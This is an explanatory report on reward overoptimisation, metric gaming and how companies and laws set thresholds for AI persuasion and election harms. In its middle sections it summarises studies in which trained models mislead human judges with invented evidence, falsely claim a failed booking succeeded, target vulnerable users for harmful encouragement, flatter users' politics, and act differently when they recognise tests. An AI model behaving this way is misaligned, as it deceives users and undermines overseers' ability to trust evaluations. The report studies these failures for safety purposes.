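Gao and colleagues measured how far developers can optimise a proxy before further optimisation makes the results worse. They studied reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Human labels are expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised a language model against them. True quality rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. When they generated n answers and kept the one with the best score, the gain in true quality followed

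R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the original model would produce. Because the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, d grows slowly with n. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's faults reduce it. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β.

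With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best result comes from choosing among about 150 answers, and choosing among 24 million would be no better than taking the first answer. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it predicted results for up to 60,000. Results for reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, followed a similar curve with βd replaced by β log d.

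Larger reward models and more preference data gave better results. A penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping training early. Independent normal errors alone can't explain why quality eventually fell.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same pattern for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Such training can exploit the length of answers, but correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

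Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds about log M, more optimisation adds risk but no gain. More data increases the gain, but very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would increase it by about 41 per cent, and doubling it would take about a trillion comparisons. The formula closely fitted the experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. Both studies therefore measured how one model's scores diverge from another's. Real voters could differ from a reward model in ways that neither formula describes.

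### Who does the gaming

A model can learn to exploit a flawed score without planning to. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so if a judge overlooks falsehoods in confident, well-organised answers, the model will tend to produce more such falsehoods. This is the regressional or extremal variant of Goodhart's law, and the developer causes it by training the model to raise its score.

Developers can also improve a score without changing the model. Suppose a chatbot fails on 5 per cent of election prompts. If its developer tries five test sets of 300 prompts each and publishes the best result, the published rate will average about 3.5 per cent. This can happen without dishonesty, because the team may sincerely believe that the other four sets were flawed. The developer can also move the threshold or change what counts as a failure, for example by treating a soft refusal as a full one.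 *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that current business practices make Goodhart's law more damaging.

Users reword requests until one succeeds, as the builders of the Malaysian influence platform did. Users only need to know whether a filter blocked them, not how it works. A filter's recall on messages that people wrote before it existed therefore tends to overstate how much it catches later.

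Political actors can contest the definition of a harm without changing the model or the message. A party whose posts a filter often blocks might lobby to narrow "misleading" to "false", or ask for a new category that covers its rivals' favourite claims. This fits Campbell's law, which says that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures".

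But people can object to a definition without trying to game it. The participants in Nguyen and colleagues' workshops found real gaps in the definition of erasure, and a political party may be right that a filter treats it unfairly. The party's motives are hard to establish, so it is more useful to check how its proposed change would affect posts from every party.

### Training for human approval

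The experiments on reward models used other models in place of people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same kind of training could teach a model to mislead real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training a model on human preferences.

The researchers trained small language models on two tasks with known answers, which were answering a question about a long passage with an argument for the answer, and writing a program. For the questions, they tried one reward model based on general preferences between chatbots and another based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

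The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with a limit of 3 minutes, and 10 students to judge the programs, with a limit of 10 minutes. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output was produced before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
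| Questions, specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the outputs were hardly more correct. In the second row, the judges did worse than chance after training. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the change. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain it either, since the judges used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

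After training, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. In one case, a model cited made-up economic statistics, and the judge wrote that the figures showed the answer was correct. The models' programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones could pass every test a judge wrote.

When the researchers rewarded correctness instead of approval, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. The result doesn't show that the models intended to deceive anyone, and a probe that almost perfectly detected deliberately sabotaged programs did little better than chance on these models.

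These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024, and the judges had little time, though a volunteer checking a chatbot's answers about voter registration may have even less. The result also weakens the usual method of validation. If training makes errors harder for people to spot, human labels that were reliable for the old model's outputs may be unreliable for the new one's. High agreement between an LLM judge and people could then mean that the same arguments mislead both.

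### Training on thumbs up from users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a different team from the one behind DisElect, studied what happens when the approval comes from users. They trained Llama 3 8B on simulated thumbs up and thumbs down in four settings:

- In conversations resembling therapy, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.
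- In a booking task, the booking tool failed, and the model learned to claim success or talk the user out of the trip.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, the model learned to leave out the risks.
- When users asked political questions, it inferred their opinions and learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinions were.

At the start, the safety-trained model behaved well in nearly all cases outside the third setting, though it already tended somewhat to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of further training.

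At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour. In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only some users did. Even when these users were 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to identify them from their background and encourage their harmful behaviour, while it treated the others appropriately.

That pattern is hard to detect with an average. If the model harmed every vulnerable user and nobody else, its overall harm rate would be 2 per cent. A random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of including no vulnerable user. A test that simulated only independent-minded users would detect none of the harm. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before the training.

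The simulation probably made targeting easier than it would be in practice. Williams and colleagues had another model write background details implying that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and real users rarely come with such a description. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The experiment shows that training can produce targeting when the cues are available, but it doesn't measure how often commercial training does so.

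### Training to win simulated votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested models competing for votes. They gave two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the biographies of real congressional candidates and had them write campaign statements. GPT-4o mini played 20 voters, who compared pairs of statements and explained their choices. El and Zou trained one version of each model on the winning statements and a second on both the winning statements and the voters' comments. GPT-4o then checked for disinformation in the models' statements about 1,024 other candidates.

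| Model and training | Vote share against the untrained model | Statements with disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning statements | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% |
| Qwen, with voters' comments | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Llama, winning statements | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Llama, with voters' comments | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. The 22.3 per cent is also a relative increase. It amounts to about 13 more statements out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The researchers averaged three runs of the automated judge, which reduces the effect of its inconsistency but doesn't enlarge the sample of candidates.

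El and Zou also repeated the experiment with voters described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biography. Disinformation didn't change on average, but populist rhetoric increased with both kinds of voter, by 9.8 per cent with the first and 19.3 per cent with the second. They suggest that populist language may appeal across demographic groups, while disinformation may work by appealing to worldviews that only the biographies described.

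The evidence that competing for votes increases disinformation is weak, but there is better evidence that it increases populism. El and Zou count populism as a harm because they say it oversimplifies issues and divides people, but whether it is harmful is a political question. They tested only the sales version of the experiment on real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions 56 per cent of the time. Real voters might also punish false claims that the simulated voters could not check. OpenAI's training service rejected the researchers' attempt to train GPT-4o mini because the data concerned elections.

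### Models that recognise tests

A model's test score can also overstate how well it behaves in use if the model treats the two situations differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it examined represent evaluation and deployment differently in at least some of their layers. Earlier research suggests that larger models are better at distinguishing the two. The paper also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

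Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. If it does, the measured harm rate is

measured rate = r × h₁ + (1 − r) × h₀

where r is the share of test prompts that the model recognises, h₁ is its harm rate on those prompts and h₀ is its harm rate on the rest. If a model recognises 80 per cent of the prompts, never causes harm on those and causes harm on 5 per cent of the others, the test will report 1 per cent. In ordinary use, where it has no test to recognise, the rate could be five times as high.

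Evaluators could correct the result if they knew r, but what a model writes about being tested may not match what it represents internally. If the model in this example mentioned the test on only 20 per cent of the prompts, an evaluator who used that figure as r would estimate a true rate of 1.25 per cent. The bias can also go the other way, since a model that treats a request as fiction or a harmless exercise may comply when it would refuse a real user.

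A more direct check is to write each request in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that resembles ordinary use, and compare the harm rates. Realistic prompts matter here. Smith and colleagues found that newer models considered most MASK prompts implausible, which is a reason for caution. The comparison can still miss an effect if the model recognises both forms as tests.

### What the remedies leave open

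No remedy covers all four kinds of gaming.

| Remedy | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private test items | Outsiders can't inspect the items | A model that exploits the judge's errors |
| Several dissimilar judges | More computing and validation | Errors that the judges share |
| A bounded target | Some real improvement | Users and models that cause harm outside the rule |
| A measure kept out of training | Data that could have improved the model | A developer who selects versions by that measure |
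| New tests at intervals | Fresh labels and a break in the trend | Models that recognise the new tests too |
| Outcome audits | Time and users' cooperation | Rare harms and disputes about what counts as harm |

Keeping test items private, as MASK does with 500 of its items, stops a developer from training on the answers. But if the judge used in training also scores the private items, a model that has learned to exploit that judge will do well on them too. A separate measure that isn't used in training is a stronger check. For example, a developer could train with an LLM judge and have fact-checkers compare a few hundred answers with official records. Wen and colleagues used a separate measure to discover the gap between approval and correctness. But if the developer keeps retraining until the fact-checkers' figure improves, that figure becomes a target too.

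Using one judge both to clean the training data and to assess the result is especially risky. Williams and colleagues tried removing training conversations that an LLM judge flagged as problematic. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests.

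Using several judges helps to the extent that their errors differ. In the earlier example, selecting an output that scored 2 units below average gave a real improvement of 1 unit. Averaging four judges with independent errors raises that to 1.6 units, but if the errors of each pair of judges have a correlation of 0.5, the improvement is only 1.23 units. Judges built on similar language models may well have correlated errors, as with the three that had trouble recognising flattery. Developers can also use the worst score instead of the average, which makes one judge's blind spot harder to exploit but blocks more legitimate answers.

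With a bounded target, the developer knows when to stop. The target might be an exact rule, such as matching every polling address to the official register, or a limit on how far training can change the model. Skalse and colleagues also mention quantilisers, methods that choose at random from the better-scoring options instead of always taking the best. In the example with one faulty draft in a thousand, choosing the best of 1,000 drafts picks a faulty one 63 per cent of the time. Choosing at random from the best 100 of those drafts does so only about 1 per cent of the time, but it lowers the average score, even when the judge is right.

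New tests limit how long anyone can tune a system to the old ones, and they can include recent false claims. To keep results comparable, evaluators need to run the old and new tests on the same model at least once. Similarly, when a platform changes a definition, it needs to score the same set of posts under both versions and publish both results, so readers can see how much of an improvement came from the new wording.

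An outcome audit measures what happened to the people who read the model's answers. For instance, a company could ask a random sample of users when and where they can vote and compare their replies with official information. The model can't improve that result by rewording its answers unless users end up knowing more. But an average can still hide harm to a small group. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable and half of them have the wrong information, compared with 5 per cent of other users, the overall rate is 5.9 per cent. A survey of 2,000 people couldn't reliably distinguish that from 5 per cent, and it would include only about 40 of the vulnerable users. To detect the harm, the company would have to know which group to look for and survey more of its members.

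## How are harm scores turned into decisions?

To act on a harm score, somebody has to choose a threshold and decide what happens to anything that crosses it. A filter might block a message, a monitor might pass an account to an investigator, and a company might hold back a new model. A better score makes these decisions more accurate, but where to set the threshold still depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

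Suppose a filter estimates the probability, p, that a message is election disinformation. Let B be the cost of blocking a harmless message and M the cost of missing a harmful one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × B

which can be rearranged as

p > B / (B + M)

If a missed message is nine times as bad as a wrongly blocked one, the probability threshold for blocking is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. If wrongful blocking is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent. Two platforms could get the same probabilities from the same filter and still block very different messages because they value political speech differently.

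The harm from a mistake also depends on the action. When users ask Claude about voter registration or polling places, Anthropic shows them a banner that links to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information. An unnecessary banner does almost no harm, so a company could reasonably add one to any answer with at least a 1 per cent chance of misleading a voter. The same company might require a 10 per cent chance before it asked a person to review an answer, and an 80 per cent chance before it blocked one.

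The rule works only if the probability is calibrated, meaning that about 10 per cent of the messages scored at 10 per cent break the rules. A classifier's raw score often isn't calibrated. If only 30 of every 100 messages with a score of 0.8 are disinformation, a platform that meant to block at 80 per cent is actually blocking at 30 per cent. To fix this, evaluators can have people label a random sample of messages at each score and use the share they find harmful as the probability for that score. They need to repeat the labelling when the mix of messages changes, as it probably will in the last days of a campaign.

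A benchmark's failure rate can't serve as p either. Yu and colleagues found that benchmark builders sometimes present such rates as probabilities of unsafe behaviour, although the rates apply only to the prompts in the test. They recommend calling the rates observed frequencies.

### Why most alarms about a rare harm are false

Suppose people have 1 million political conversations with a chatbot, and 1,000 of them break the rules. A filter catches 95 per cent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,000.

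| | Breaks the rules | Doesn't break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags | 950 | 9,990 |
| Filter doesn't flag | 50 | 989,010 |

The filter classifies about 99 per cent of all the conversations correctly, but only 950 of its 10,940 flags, about 9 per cent, are correct. If one conversation in ten broke the rules, instead of one in a thousand, 91 per cent of the flags would be correct. On a test set that is half harmful, like Anthropic's 600 election prompts, 99 per cent would be. A developer who sees only the test result could therefore badly misjudge how the filter will perform in use.

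If the company blocks everything the filter flags, it stops more than ten legitimate conversations for each harmful one. By the cost rule, that makes sense only if a miss is more than ten times as bad as a wrongful block. The next table compares this with three alternatives. The first is a higher threshold, at which the filter catches 70 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. In the second, human reviewers check each flag, confirming 90 per cent of the correct flags and 5 per cent of the false ones. The third uses a second filter that is as accurate as the original and makes its errors independently.

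| Method | Harmful conversations blocked | Legitimate conversations blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Filter with a higher threshold | 700 | 999 | 41% |
| Filter, then human reviewers | 855 | 500 | 63% |
| Filter, then an independent filter | 903 | 100 | 90% |

The last row is too good to expect in practice. If both filters were trained on similar data, they will probably flag many of the same innocent messages, and if the second were a copy of the first, it would remove no false alarms. Human reviewers' job is also harder than the table suggests, because the filter has already let the obviously harmless conversations through. If they wrongly confirmed 20 per cent of the false flags instead of 5, only 30 per cent of the blocks would be correct. But reviewers can look at evidence that the filter lacks, such as other requests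 from the same account.

Reviewing 10,940 flags at two minutes each would also take about 365 hours. The company has to decide whether to hold flagged messages or let them through until they are reviewed. On polling day, holding a true report about a closed polling station for six hours may be as bad as deleting it, but a false report that is let through can do its damage in that time.

### What wrongful blocking costs

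Even if a filter wrongly flags only 1 per cent of legitimate conversations, the errors can be concentrated in one group. Suppose 5 per cent of the legitimate conversations are in Spanish, and the filter wrongly flags 10 per cent of those. They would account for half of the 9,990 false alarms. A legitimate conversation in Spanish would be almost 20 times as likely to be blocked as one in another language, although the overall rate would still be 1 per cent.

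Blocking a message can harm other people as well as its author. If a platform deletes a candidate's reply to an accusation, voters see the accusation without the reply. Some people may also stop raising political subjects because they expect a refusal, and no count of blocked messages would include them. A chatbot that declines to write a post usually does less harm than a platform that removes a published one, since the user can still write the post herself. Platforms therefore have a reason to set higher thresholds than chatbots.

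Appeals can reduce the harm done by wrongly blocking messages and show a company where its filter goes wrong. However, they reveal only the mistakes that somebody notices and challenges, and nobody appeals when the filter misses a harmful message. A company that adjusted its filter only in response to appeals would therefore drift towards blocking too little.

Tests with legitimate requests, such as those in Anthropic's election test, can detect some wrongful refusals before release. But a system that answers all 300 legitimate requests in a test could still refuse about 1 per cent of such requests in use, the rate that produced 9,990 false alarms in the example.

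### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

A company can also set a threshold for a whole model. Several large developers publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the level at which each would require extra safeguards. The developers disagree about whether to include persuasion and manipulation.

In a beta version of its framework, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk and graded each on a scale from low to critical. Persuasion was one of them, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, in the second version of the document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

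- Plausible: a causal path leads from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

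OpenAI pointed to its definition of severe harm and wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it didn't assess them against each of the five criteria. Severity is the clearest obstacle. A chatbot that reversed an election result might kill nobody and cause no calculable economic damage, so it might not meet this definition. People also ran influence operations long before 2021, although not with a tool that could talk to millions of voters individually.

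Persuasion is easier to measure than OpenAI's removal of it might suggest. Researchers have run randomised trials of AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people, which they could never do with a biological weapon. But they don't yet know how large a change in opinion would lead to severe harm, and OpenAI's criterion requires that link.

OpenAI created a list of "research categories" for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but still need study, and moved nuclear and radiological threats there. It left persuasion off that list too, arguing that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists three measures that would deal with persuasion instead, namely OpenAI's Model Spec (a public guide to how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations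 of misuse.

According to Fortune (2025), some experts praised the new framework's clearer risk categories, while others criticised the removal of persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentator on the forum LessWrong also rejected the removal and argued more generally that it is a mistake to defend only against threats one can describe in detail.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework and therefore needed stronger safeguards. A model equally exceptional at persuasion would not trigger any such requirement, because persuasion is not a tracked category. That could change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

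OpenAI also reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency, and acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect them, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The Model Spec sets out how a model should behave, but it doesn't specify how persuasive a model can become before OpenAI delays its release.

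OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework includes "harmful manipulation" among its risks and mentions election interference as an example. It sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other risks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It estimates the probability and severity of the other harms, but not yet of this one. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before release.

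The two documents also define severe harm differently. The newer one covers incidents that contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than the older one's thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. When OpenAI announced the newer document, it said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

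### Google's level and Anthropic's tests

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to add to harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The definition is unchanged in the April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

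Google also labels this level exploratory, and its published definition contains no number. Google sets "alert thresholds" to give warning before a model reaches a critical level, and these may combine test results with experts' opinions. It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests with human participants to track this capability (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) presents the level and the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues as parts of the same effort. In those experiments, Gemini 3 Pro changed the minds of about 14 more people in every hundred on public policy than one-sided cards did, even without instructions to manipulate. We cannot tell from the definition whether that is "substantial",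 or whether an opinion about facial recognition counts as high stakes.

If a model stays below all the levels, Google considers its risk acceptable under the framework. Before publicly releasing a model that reaches the manipulation level, Google requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that safeguards have reduced the risk enough. In judging that risk, Google may consider whether other companies' models are just as capable and less well protected, so it could decide that a manipulative model adds little danger because similar ones are already available.

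The 2026 version adds lower levels for harms that are significant but not severe. These levels cover weapons and the risk that a model undermines human control, but not manipulation. Google also recommends only moderate protection against theft of a manipulative model, reasoning that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. But people can respond to a slow harm only if somebody notices it, and an ordinary poll would miss a shift large enough to decide a close election.

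Anthropic bases its election safeguards on usage rules, which it supports with tests before release and monitoring afterwards. It says the monitoring lets it focus on actual misuse without hindering ordinary conversations.

However, Anthropic's account of these tests gives no pass mark. Readers can't tell whether Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 90 per cent in simulated influence operations was good enough, or what Anthropic would have done if the score had been 80. When two of its models, running without safeguards, completed more than half the tasks in a test of autonomous influence operations, Anthropic wrote that the result showed a need for continued vigilance. It didn't name a result that would lead it to withhold a model.

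### What European law requires companies to measure

Three sets of European rules bear on these harms, and none of them contains a numerical threshold for manipulation.

| Rules | What has to be assessed | What is undefined | Who fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Whether a manipulative technique causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | How much harm is "significant" | Regulators and courts |
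| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Whether a model's risk of harmful manipulation is acceptable | The tests and the tiers of risk | The developer, supervised by the European Commission |
| Digital Services Act | The risks that very large platforms and search engines pose to civic discourse and elections | The indicators and the acceptable level | The platform, then its auditors and the Commission |

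Article 5 bans subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques only if they impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. To prove a case, an investigator would need evidence of the technique, a comparison with what people would have done without it, and a measure of the harm.

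Suppose a chatbot tells a voter a false story about arrests at polling stations, and it frightens her into staying home. The technique is easy to identify, and the voter may be able to say that the story changed her decision. But it isn't obvious whether one missed vote is a significant harm, or whether the harm becomes significant only when thousands of people stay home.

Akbulut and colleagues note that both Article 5 and the code define manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They measure smaller effects in their own experiments, partly because minor harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. They also argue that tests before release have to include the manipulative behaviour itself, since developers can observe it reliably at that stage.

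The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it set their own risk tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary that the code requires, has no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI's full framework may contain more detail, but the public can't check the company's decisions against unpublished thresholds.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks at least once a year, taking account of how severe and probable each one is. One platform could report how many false posts it removed, another how many people saw them, and a third how many users knew the date of the election. All three would describe a risk to elections, but nobody could compare the results. Common indicators, such as Science Feedback's estimates of misinformation on six platforms, would help with the comparison but wouldn't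 determine how much misinformation is too much.

Letting companies choose the measures at first makes sense because they know their own systems, and a metric written into law in 2022 or 2024 might already be out of date. But a company can choose a measure on which it does well, and optimising for that measure can make it less informative.

### Whether to act on a weak measure

OpenAI has a reasonable case for leaving persuasion out of a framework built on thresholds. A persuasion score doesn't separate honest arguments from manipulation, so a strict limit could penalise a model for explaining things well. A company would also have to decide which changes in political opinion are harmful, and many people wouldn't trust it to do that. A low score could also create false confidence, because the harm may come from many small effects that no laboratory experiment reproduces.

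Monitoring can also find problems that tests miss, such as the Russian campaign with the fake research centre, but only while the company can see how people use the model. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), anyone can run the model privately, and the company can't watch for abuse or withdraw the model. OpenAI has published the weights of several models, including gpt-oss-120b. Testing before such a release is the company's main chance to discover a problem.

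Leaving a harm out of the framework is also a judgement about it. In practice, it sets the threshold so high that no result could delay a release because of that harm. A listed category, even a vague one, gives researchers inside the company a reason to ask for experiments and gives outsiders a basis for demanding results. Google's framework is better on this point, although its level needs a much clearer definition.

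How strong the evidence has to be should depend on what the company plans to do with it. Suppose a delay costs a company and its users 1 unit, and would prevent a manipulation campaign that costs society 50. The delay is worthwhile if the probability of the campaign is above 1/50, or 2 per cent. If experts' estimates range from 0.5 to 10 per cent, they can't agree on whether to delay. But suppose that limiting access for the first month costs only 0.1 units and halves the risk. This is worthwhile if

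0.5 × 50 × p > 0.1, so p > 0.4 per cent

All the experts would then support limited access, even though they disagree about the delay. They could still dispute how much harm the campaign would do. If the harm were 10 units instead of 50, limited access would be justified only at a probability above 2 per cent, and some experts would object.

A weak measure is therefore better suited to cheap, reversible steps, such as further tests or limited access, than to banning a model or deleting political speech. A company can make such a measure more useful by committing to a response before seeing the result. For example, Google could announce that an outside team will repeat the experiment before a model's full release if the model changes the minds of 20 more people in every hundred than static cards do. The threshold of 20 would be somewhat arbitrary, but critics could argue about it in advance,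 and Google would find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever score its model got was acceptable.
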